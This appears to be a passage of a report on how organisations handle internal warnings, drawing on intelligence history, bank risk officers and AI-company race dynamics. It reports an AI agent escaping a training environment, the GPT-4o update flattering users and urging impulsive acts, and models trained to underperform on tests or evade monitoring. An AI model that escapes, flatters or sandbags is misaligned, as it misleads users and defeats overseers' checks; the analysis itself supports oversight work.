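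Noticing a problem is often easier than resolving it. David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21 for *It's about power*. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, because they feared for their jobs or the company's incentives discouraged it.

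These samples are small, and people with frustrating experiences may be more eager to give interviews. The studies also provide little evidence about how often the staff were right. A product manager who turned down a weak complaint would probably describe the episode differently from the person who made it.

### When filtering is useful

The obvious defence of filtering is that leaders can't read everything. An executive who received every employee's concerns would soon face the overload described earlier, and might miss the serious warnings. Proctor counts triage, or sorting threats by urgency, as part of the job of warning. Some of the officers who stopped reports about Gaza presumably thought they were doing triage.

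Filtering makes the warnings that reach an executive more reliable, as its defenders say, only if managers pass on true warnings at a higher rate than false ones. Suppose 100 warnings enter the chain and 10 of them are true. If each of four managers passes on 80% of warnings, regardless of whether they are true, about 41 reach the executive, and about 4 of those are true. The executive has less to read, but the proportion of true warnings hasn't changed. If each manager instead passes on 95% of the true warnings and half of the false ones, about 14 reach the executive, and about 8 of those are true.

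To filter reports well, managers also need to consider them together. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of happening, and a type of report is twice as likely to come in if an attack is coming. One such report raises the chance to about 4%, still below a threshold of 5%, so a manager could reasonably set it aside. Five independent reports raise it to about 40%, but a manager who judges each one separately will discard them all. The observers in Israel had similar evidence. A single visit to the fence by a man with a map meant little, but he came every day, which meant more. The observers also expressed their concern in many ways, from bare descriptions to confident predictions of invasion. Hanauer and Connell suggest standard terms for likelihood and confidence, which would make such reports easier to combine.

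The sign of harmful filtering is that people demand more proof of bad news than of good news. The week before the October 7 attack, briefers told Israeli leaders that Hamas was deterred and left out the attack plan and the warnings about it. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers asked the engineers for proof that the cold was dangerous and accepted much weaker evidence that it was safe. A manager can check herself by asking whether she would have stopped the same report if acting on it would not have harmed her unit. She may not answer honestly, so it is better if someone with no stake in the project also reads the report.

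Executives can also check the filter if managers record which warnings they stop and why. An executive could read ten of the stopped warnings, chosen at random, in an hour or two each month. If most are trivial, the managers are saving her time. If the serious ones tend to concern products about to launch, she has found a problem that her managers were unlikely to report.

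## The relationship between analysts and policymakers

Someone with no stake in a project can judge a warning about it fairly, but she may not understand the project well, and the executive who decides how to respond may barely know her. Intelligence agencies have argued about this problem since the 1940s. Analysts who work apart from policymakers find it easier to be objective, but policymakers often ignore them. Policymakers listen more to analysts who work closely with them, but those analysts may start telling them what they want to hear.

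### Sherman Kent's case for distance

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, led research teams in American intelligence during the Second World War. In 1945 the government moved his organisation to the State Department, which then divided the researchers among the offices that made policy for each region. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* calls it probably the most influential book ever written on American intelligence analysis.

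Kent thought good administration could solve most of the problems of working for a policymaker, such as bosses who waste analysts' time on trivial questions. But he saw no way to keep analysts in that position from bending their analysis to fit the boss's wishes and fears. Analysts have enough trouble reaching sound judgments without also worrying about which conclusion the boss would like, so he wanted them in a separate organisation.

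He conceded, though, that it was more dangerous for analysts to be too far from policymakers than too close, and he called intelligence that people ignore useless. His compromise was to keep analysts independent but have them constantly ask policymakers what they needed to know. He grew warier after joining the CIA in 1950, and told a colleague that analysts who spent time with policymakers would begin to "serve power rather than truth".

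In lectures after his retirement, Kent said the right distance between analysts and policymakers depended on the task. Davis reconstructs the lectures from Kent's handwritten notes in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*. With warnings, Kent thought they were too far apart. Analysts dread missing something, so they warn too much. Policymakers know this, and they know that even a minor crisis can tie up 100 officials in planning. Kent's main remedy was for the two sides to talk more.

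But he thought analysts and policymakers were sometimes too close when they judged what an adversary would do. In September 1962 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union probably would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The president's most important advisers on the Soviet Union agreed, so hardly anyone was left to question it. Closeness can help an analyst get a warning heard, but it also makes her more likely to share the policymaker's mistakes, so she may have no warning to give.

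### Robert Gates's case for closeness

Robert Gates ran the CIA's analysis directorate from 1982 to 1986. He had served on the National Security Council staff, where he saw which reports policymakers used and which they scorned. He complained that the agency's analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. He wanted them "down in the trenches with the policymakers", because otherwise they couldn't know what would be relevant or when a decision was due. He also wanted every assessment to state what it implied for American policy.

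Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist, had gone further in a 1949 review of Kent's book. He thought analysts were too preoccupied with predicting events and should help leaders influence them. For example, he wanted an analyst to explain what would determine whether General de Gaulle took power in France, and how outsiders could affect the outcome, rather than predict that he would take power in six months. This kind of analysis is more useful to a leader, but it also draws the analyst into planning policy.

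Many CIA analysts resisted Gates, and some quoted Kent against him. When the Senate considered Gates for CIA director in 1991, former analysts accused him of slanting reports about the Soviet Union. The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction* found it credible that he had blocked reports that challenged a hard line and promoted shoddy ones that supported it, including a paper linking Moscow to the 1981 attempt to kill the Pope. His defenders pointed out that the CIA had also produced findings that the Reagan administration disliked. For example, The Nation reports that the agency found Soviet military spending was levelling off while the defense secretary was issuing dire warnings. Some unwelcome findings did get through, but the agency may still have blocked others.

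### What counts as politicization

*Politicization* means bending analysis to suit what policymakers want to hear. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, defines it slightly more broadly in *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an SMU interview about his book *Fixing the Facts*. He includes analysts who slant their findings to fit their own political views. He doesn't count ordinary contact between analysts and policymakers, which is necessary for intelligence to be useful.

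Rovner thinks politicization mainly makes analysts sound more certain than they should. It happens when the evidence allows several interpretations and someone wants to use it to win an argument. Hedged estimates don't help them do that, so people exaggerate the estimates and pretend everyone agrees. The opposite problem is neglect, where policymakers ignore intelligence.

Betts, who argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, focuses more on what protects analysts. *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* (2025) points out that most American intelligence agencies belong to a department that makes policy, such as Defense or State. The CIA does not, so its analysts could traditionally disagree with those departments without hurting their careers. Betts thinks this protection has disappeared. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, fired the top managers of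 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies. The council had produced an assessment that undercut the legal basis for deporting Venezuelan migrants. A spokesperson for Gabbard said her changes to the council were meant to end politicization.

Putting analysts in a separate organisation can protect them from a department that dislikes their findings, but not from someone who can fire the head of that organisation.

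### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They wrote the estimate in about three weeks, after senators asked for one ahead of a vote on authorising war. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

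The official inquiries mainly blamed bad analysis. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials pressured analysts to change their judgments about the weapons. A presidential commission reached the same conclusion in 2005, though it added that analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion, but found that writing a public dossier on the weapons had strained the intelligence officials who normally wrote neutral assessments.

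Some Democrats on the Senate committee disagreed with its conclusion about pressure. They wrote that the CIA's ombudsman for politicization had told the committee that the "hammering" of analysts over Iraq was harder than any he had seen in his 32 years at the agency. According to SMU, Rovner's book shows that the inquiries in both countries were "fundamentally wrong". Rovner (2012) blames the flawed estimates on pressure from policymakers and a complete collapse in their relations with intelligence agencies.

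One reason to doubt the inquiries is that pressure can work without anyone giving an order. An analyst who knows that the White House will challenge every doubt she raises may check evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction much more carefully than evidence that it did. She could then honestly tell an inquiry that nobody made her change her conclusions.

The political scientist Robert Jervis largely accepted the inquiries' findings on political pressure. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also thought Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Officials pressed CIA analysts hardest on the supposed links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and the analysts mostly resisted.

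Pressure probably made the agencies more confident but did not create their belief in the weapons. They had suspected Iraq for years, partly because inspectors had found a much larger nuclear programme than expected after the 1991 Gulf War. But inspectors left Iraq in 1998, so by 2002 the agencies had little new evidence to justify being so sure. Rovner's account would explain their confidence, but so would the fear of missing another threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

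Robert Hutchings, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in 2004, recalls warning that year that the insurgency in Iraq was growing and that the American occupation was causing it. Pielke quotes him in *The Politicization of Intelligence* as saying that nobody on the policy side wanted to consider judgments so contrary to their hopes. Hutchings is defending his own organisation's record, but if he is right, the same administration accepted exaggerated intelligence that supported its plans, then two years later ignored better intelligence that didn't.

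### Whether a warner should recommend action

Kent thought analysts could compare policies when asked, but only "without indicating choice". This is still the norm in most Western intelligence services. It protects analysts' credibility, because a leader who suspects that an analyst is campaigning for a policy will wonder whether the analyst has exaggerated the threat. The norm also has a democratic basis, because voters can remove politicians but not analysts.

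An analyst who gives a warning is asking policymakers for attention, and usually for action too. Grabo wrote that when vital interests are at stake, a warning is useless unless it convinces the policymaker and leads to some action. But she also thought policymakers might have good reasons to show more restraint than analysts would like, such as the risk of provoking an attack.

Older writers mostly held that a warning succeeds only if someone acts on it. Proctor points out that this standard in effect makes the warner an advocate for a policy. The intelligence officers he consulted overwhelmingly preferred a different standard, that a warning should prompt a decision, which could be to do nothing. He suggests that warnings need an "advocate" who understands the leader's priorities and can present the warning in terms she will grasp, without arguing for a particular policy. The best person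 may be a trusted member of the leader's inner circle. That fits the research on persuasion, but someone who adapts a warning to suit a leader's priorities may be tempted to soften it.

Davis (2003) instead thinks analysts should identify and evaluate ways to reduce a threat, and leave policymakers to recommend and choose among them. Writing after the attacks of September 2001, he thought officials had received and believed general warnings about al-Qaeda but had not taken proportionate measures. Some observers called this "inconvenient warning". Policymakers had also complained that analysts showed little awareness of how many resources policymakers would have to move if they took every warning seriously. An analyst who compares the costs and benefits of several measures at least addresses that complaint.

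Davis also wanted policymakers to help choose which threats analysts study and which signs of danger they watch for, so that policymakers would trust the resulting warnings more. His rough model was Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence officers write assessments together. But a few months before his proposal, that committee had approved the dossier on Iraqi weapons that Butler later criticised. Policymakers who help to write a warning are more likely to believe it, but they can also influence its content.

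Safety staff at an AI company have more reason to recommend action than intelligence analysts do, because executives are not elected and safety staff often know better than executives which safeguards would work. Safety staff can usually estimate how likely the harm is and how much of it a measure would prevent, while executives know more about what the measure would cost. So an employee can recommend a measure and let the executive correct her estimate of the cost. She should write down the probability of harm before deciding what to recommend. Otherwise she may raise it, perhaps without noticing, until it supports the measure she prefers.

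### Risk officers at American banks

Banks offer some measured evidence on whether it helps to give the people who warn a higher rank. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they scored the strength of each group's risk management with an index built from six facts:

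- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in banking and finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They compared this index with *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year. The average bank lost 4.7% on such days. Banks with stronger risk management in one year had lower tail risk in the next. When the index was one standard deviation higher, tail risk was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical model. At that level, an average bank would have lost about 4.1% to 4.4% on its worst days instead of 4.7%.

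Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, with fewer bad loans and higher profits. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. These banks also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that result disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

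It is harder to tell whether the risk officers caused any of this. A cautious bank might take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well, without the officer changing anything. The banks that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management afterwards and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, which suggests that banks' attitudes to risk were quite fixed.

Ellul and Yerramilli partly deal with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting culture. The link between the index and tail risk remained. But a bank that became more cautious in a given year could have both cut its risks and promoted its risk officer. Further tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, although the researchers admit the two explanations are very hard to separate.

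The study is better evidence about rank than about independence. None of the six facts shows whether the risk officer could block a trade or the chief executive could fire her. Having a chief risk officer can't by itself have protected banks, since every bank in the sample had one by 2008.

### Three places for safety staff

AI companies can put safety staff in product teams, in a separate advisory unit, or in a unit or board committee that can block a release. Many companies will want to combine these.

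Safety staff inside a product team learn about hazards early, when a fix may take a few days' work instead of delaying the launch. They also know whom to talk to. But their manager usually has a launch date to meet and influences their pay and promotion, the arrangement Kent objected to at the State Department. As Rovner would expect, the staff are more likely to become a bit too confident that the product is safe than to hide anything serious.

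A separate advisory unit can disagree with a product team more easily, provided that its head does not report to the executive in charge of products. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this kind of advisory role, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. The main danger is that a company will neglect such a unit, by telling it about a product late or by launching despite its advice.

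Executives can't ignore a unit that can block a release, but product teams may tell it less because anything they reveal could stop their launch. The unit may also block too many releases. Suppose a release should be delayed if the chance of an accident is at least 5%. If the unit bears half of the harm from an accident, mostly as blame, but only a tenth of the harm from a delay, its own threshold will be a fifth as high, or 1%. It would then block a release with a 2% chance of an accident, even though the delay would do more harm than good. An executive who answers mainly for sales would make the opposite mistake and allow releases that should be delayed.

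A board committee should be better at weighing both costs, since the board is responsible for the whole company. But its members depend on others for information and may not understand what they hear. In the bank study, risk committees met about five times a year on average, and in 69% of cases they had no independent member with financial industry experience. A committee like that would struggle to judge an AI model's hacking abilities a week before launch.

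The bank study did not compare risk officers who could block decisions with those who could only advise, so it can't settle which arrangement is best. A reasonable compromise, close to what Kent recommended in 1949, would be for safety staff to work alongside product teams while a separate unit decides their pay and promotion. Davis describes something similar at the CIA, which lends analysts to policymaking offices for a year or two. The company could let safety staff block decisions only for the worst hazards, where even a small chance of harm justifies a delay.

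### Where the comparison with governments fails

Intelligence analysts mostly warn about what foreigners might do, whereas safety staff warn about something their own company is building. A warning is therefore also a criticism of their colleagues' work, and possibly of a decision made by the executive who receives it. That gives the executive an extra reason to doubt the warning, and makes it more important to protect safety staff from retaliation.

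The distance Kent wanted between analysts and policymakers is also less practical at an AI company. He wanted analysts to supply knowledge of the outside world and leave domestic politics to policymakers. Kendall objected that this made analysts stop their research at the country's borders, even when what they were studying continued inside them. At an AI company, nearly everything that matters is inside the company. How dangerous a model is depends on how the company trains it, what tools it has and who can use it. Safety staff who don't know the company's plans for these things can't assess the hazard. But the company has more control over the hazard than a government has over a foreign army, since it can change the model or decide not to release it.

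Safety staff may also own shares in the company. A CIA analyst doesn't lose money if the president believes her warning, but a safety employee with $1 million in shares would lose $50,000 on paper if her warning delayed a product and the share price fell by 5%. Shares also give her a reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the company, but not to prevent harm that falls entirely on other people, which may be the harm she knows most about. The bank study doesn't show how much this matters, because Ellul and Yerramilli left stock and options out when they measured risk officers' pay.

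## The argument that competitors make restraint pointless

An executive who owns no shares, trusts her safety staff and accepts their estimate of a danger may still release the model because she expects a rival to release something just as dangerous.

### The executive's case

Suppose safety staff tell her that a new model has a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and that three more months of work would remove the danger. She could argue for releasing it now as follows:

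1. A rival will soon release a similar system.
2. The rival is no more careful than we are.
3. Staying in front gives us influence over how the whole industry handles safety.
4. So a delay would cost a lot and prevent little.

She has evidence for some of this. Outsiders copied GPT-2 within about six months. Other companies followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, and they might have paid less attention to a company that was far behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long made a similar case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. Anthropic therefore tried to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others would have to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

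On this argument, competition raises the action threshold, C / (e × L). With the earlier figures, a delay costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, so the threshold is 5% and a 20% chance of harm easily justifies waiting. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rival's system would cause the same harm anyway. The delay then prevents only a fifth of the loss on average, and the threshold rises to 25%. If lost customers and lost influence also double the cost of the delay, the threshold becomes 50%. Both thresholds are above the 20% chance of harm, so on those figures she should release the model.

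She believes the warning entirely, so she isn't discounting it. Safety staff won't persuade her with more evidence of the hazard unless it pushes their estimate above 50%, so they would do better to question the 80% figure.

Competition can also be an excuse. To find out whether it is, a board could ask the executive whether she would publicly promise to delay if the rival also delayed. The promise would barely constrain her if the rival refused, so if she won't make it, she probably has some other reason for going ahead.

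### Testing the premises

The rival will probably release something similar, but the timing matters. If the rival is six months behind, she can spend three months on the fix and still be first. Her own release may also prompt the rival to release sooner. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

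A similar system also needn't carry the same hazard. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on how each developer trains, tests and safeguards its models. Whether the rival would cause the same harm anyway depends on the hazard too. If criminals want a model that writes malware, they can switch to the rival's. But if the danger is that the company's own AI agents will break out of a test and attack someone's servers, the rival's release doesn't prevent that attack and adds the risk of another. The 80% is then irrelevant to the calculation, and even with the doubled cost the threshold is only 10%, so the executive should wait.

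The second premise is hard for her to check. She sees what the rival launches, but not what it holds back or what its safety staff say. Outside assessments don't fully solve this. Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

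The premise is also hard to reconcile with the first one. If the rival is about as careful as she is, the same warning should make it hesitate too, unless its executives are making the same argument about her. She could find out by telling them about the hazard. Some of the rival's employees may already agree with her safety staff, since more than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

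The influence a company gains by leading is real, but it only helps if the company eventually uses it. The argument for staying in front will seem just as strong for the next model and the one after that. A company that never accepts a delay for fear of losing its lead can set an example only on measures that require little sacrifice. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that the pace of progress had to slow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes things worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

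The claim that delay costs a lot is strongest when a company can only release everything or nothing. Limiting one feature or monitoring some users more closely may lose few customers, so the threshold for those measures stays low whatever a rival does. Companies can also accept larger competitive losses than the argument suggests. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost". But it did so after an AI agent had escaped from a training environment, so the pause doesn't show that it would accept the same loss over a warning about something that hadn't happened yet.

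### How both companies end up worse off

Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth 100. If they release at the same time, now or in three months, each gets 50. If only one releases now, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that releases now also creates a 20% chance of an accident that would cost both companies 100, for instance because customers would stop trusting both. So each early release costs each company 20 on average. The table gives company A's result first.

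| | B delays | B releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A delays** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A releases now** | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B waits, A gets 60 by releasing and 50 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 10 by releasing and nothing by waiting. So A releases either way. B reasons the same way, and each gets 10 when both could have had 50 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies can reach this result even if they agree completely about the hazard.

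Even here, restraint isn't pointless. If B has already released, A can still halve the expected number of accidents by waiting. But A would lose 10 by doing so, and most of the benefit would go to B and to the public, whose losses the table leaves out.

The dilemma also disappears if the danger is great enough. Going first takes 30 from the other company, so once the chance of an accident exceeds 30%, each company does better to wait, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that people who accept that case underestimate the risks of racing, overestimate the gains, and forget that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues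 (2026) argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is less hopeful. In standard economic theory, competitors should delay an irreversible investment when a mistake would cause a very large loss. In this paper's model, the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting, and competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Which account fits depends partly on whether a company lowers the risk by holding back. If its rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, the company faces the same loss either way, so the size of that loss can't affect its choice. If each company adds a risk of its own, as in the table, a large enough loss makes waiting worthwhile.

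### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI, in which any number of teams can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

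A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all *n* teams choose the same safety level. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × enmity. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

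s × enmity / μ = 1 / n, or s = μ / (n × enmity).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity makes the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because a team gains less by cutting corners when skill varies greatly between teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

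| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to move faster. When every team's capabilities are public, the leader cuts back on safety if the second team is close behind.

But when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, as long as capability matters enough. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When μ and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

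The model suggests a problem with the executive's second premise. The worse she thinks it would be for the rival to win, the higher her enmity and the more safety she will give up to stay ahead. Two companies that each believe they are the only responsible developer could therefore run a more dangerous race than two that don't care who wins.

The percentages aren't forecasts. The model has one race and one winner, whereas AI companies keep releasing new models and share the market. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. Teams in the model can't make agreements, so its result about information isn't a general argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

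### What departing staff have said

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic later that month. His complaint is now mainly of historical interest because it predates OpenAI's current framework.

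Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In his letter he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not only from AI. He said he had repeatedly seen, including at Anthropic, how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. He did not name a decision he objected to. Anthropic thanked him for his work and said he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

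Only the third of these people, Jacob Coxon, clearly described the competition argument. He worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first". He says they believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, and that they therefore have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely.

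Two people who still work at Anthropic partly confirmed this. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, said that staff really believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If Hubinger and Marks are right, persuading Anthropic's staff that the danger is real would change little, because the staff already believe it is.

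These statements are good evidence that people inside the companies use the argument, especially since Hubinger and Marks were not justifying a departure, but they are weak evidence of how many people accept it. Employees who find the argument convincing have a reason to stay, so those who resign in protest are more likely to reject it. Some of those who resign may also be unhappy for other reasons, or about to join a competitor.

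A resignation statement also cannot show by itself that executives ignored a good warning. An investigator would need to know what the warning said, who received it and how they responded. Leike and Sharma did not publish these details, perhaps partly because departing employees still have to protect confidential information. According to Nolan, Coxon objected to the companies' whole direction.

### Changing the payoffs

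In the two-company table, a fine of more than 10 for releasing early would make waiting the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the fine would have to exceed 20.

A *windfall clause*, in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profit, would do less. Suppose a company that releases first has to give away 15. Its result falls from 60 to 45, so it would rather wait if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects the rival to release, though, it still does better by releasing. The clause makes restraint possible, but each company still needs some assurance that the other will wait.

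AI Futures Project's proposals use the law to provide that assurance. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. Another would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Because rivals could read the published work, a company would have little reason to pass off ordinary development as safety research. A third would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The last would limit the risk a company could pose, as estimated by outside assessors, to a level such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. All but the ban need auditors with deep access to the companies, and the last depends on the assessors' judgment, which companies would try to influence.

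So far American companies have mostly made promises. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government is considering giving it legal force.

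### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that these limits should evolve and that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they reason that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules, which is the same competition argument used here to support an agreement.

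They suggest measuring *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Companies measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The week before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies each adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

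Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures for pretraining loss, which is equivalent to perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The details are in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

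His first objection is that loss misses whatever a model learns after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the same problem in OpenAI's data, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining despite being released almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

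Kaplan also thinks companies could cheaply change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He wants companies to also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

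These are good objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using it alongside other measurements. More importantly, OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet bind anyone. As Constantin notes, it sets no initial limit, names nobody to check compliance and specifies no consequence for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since companies might still agree on a number. Until they do, though, an executive could endorse the proposal and still release any model.

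To bind OpenAI and its rivals, the proposal would need a numerical limit and a standard way to measure it. Mowshowitz points out that companies' perplexity scores aren't directly comparable, because they use different data and split text into different units. Testing every model on the same hidden text, and adjusting for those units, might help. Kaplan's measures would also need agreed limits, and someone outside the company would have to run the tests, because a company could train a model to do badly on them. Either plan would have to cover every company close enough to take the lead, and the penalty for cheating would have to be larger than the gain. Companies may also need governments' permission, since competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

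Outside checks conflict with companies' wish for secrecy. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. In the race model, that knowledge can make everyone less careful. Inspectors could reduce this problem by seeing the evidence privately and publishing only whether a company had kept within the limit. METR's assessment came close to this, since METR could share its main conclusions about risk despite Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors, and to let them report incidents. If its rivals did the same, executives would no longer have to guess how careful other companies were.

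## Recorded staff warnings at AI companies

Most of what the public knows so far about how AI companies treat warnings from their own staff comes from leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own accounts of what went wrong. Four cases since 2025 have enough detail to study. They concern an update to ChatGPT, a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people, poor monitoring of models during tests, and staff fears about unreleased models. In the first three, the public learned of the warning only after the harm.

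### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, some of its expert testers said the new version "felt" slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These testers are designers who know how OpenAI wants its models to behave and spend time talking to each new version. Some worried about a change in tone and style. None explicitly called the model sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter people and agree with them, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

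OpenAI doesn't name the people who decided to launch the update. They had to weigh a few impressions against a lot of favourable data. Automated tests of the model's behaviour mostly looked good, and so did an A/B test in which OpenAI measured how a small number of users reacted to the new version. OpenAI launched the update because those users seemed to like it.

The launch finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model was clearly behaving badly. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It said the launch had been "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good.

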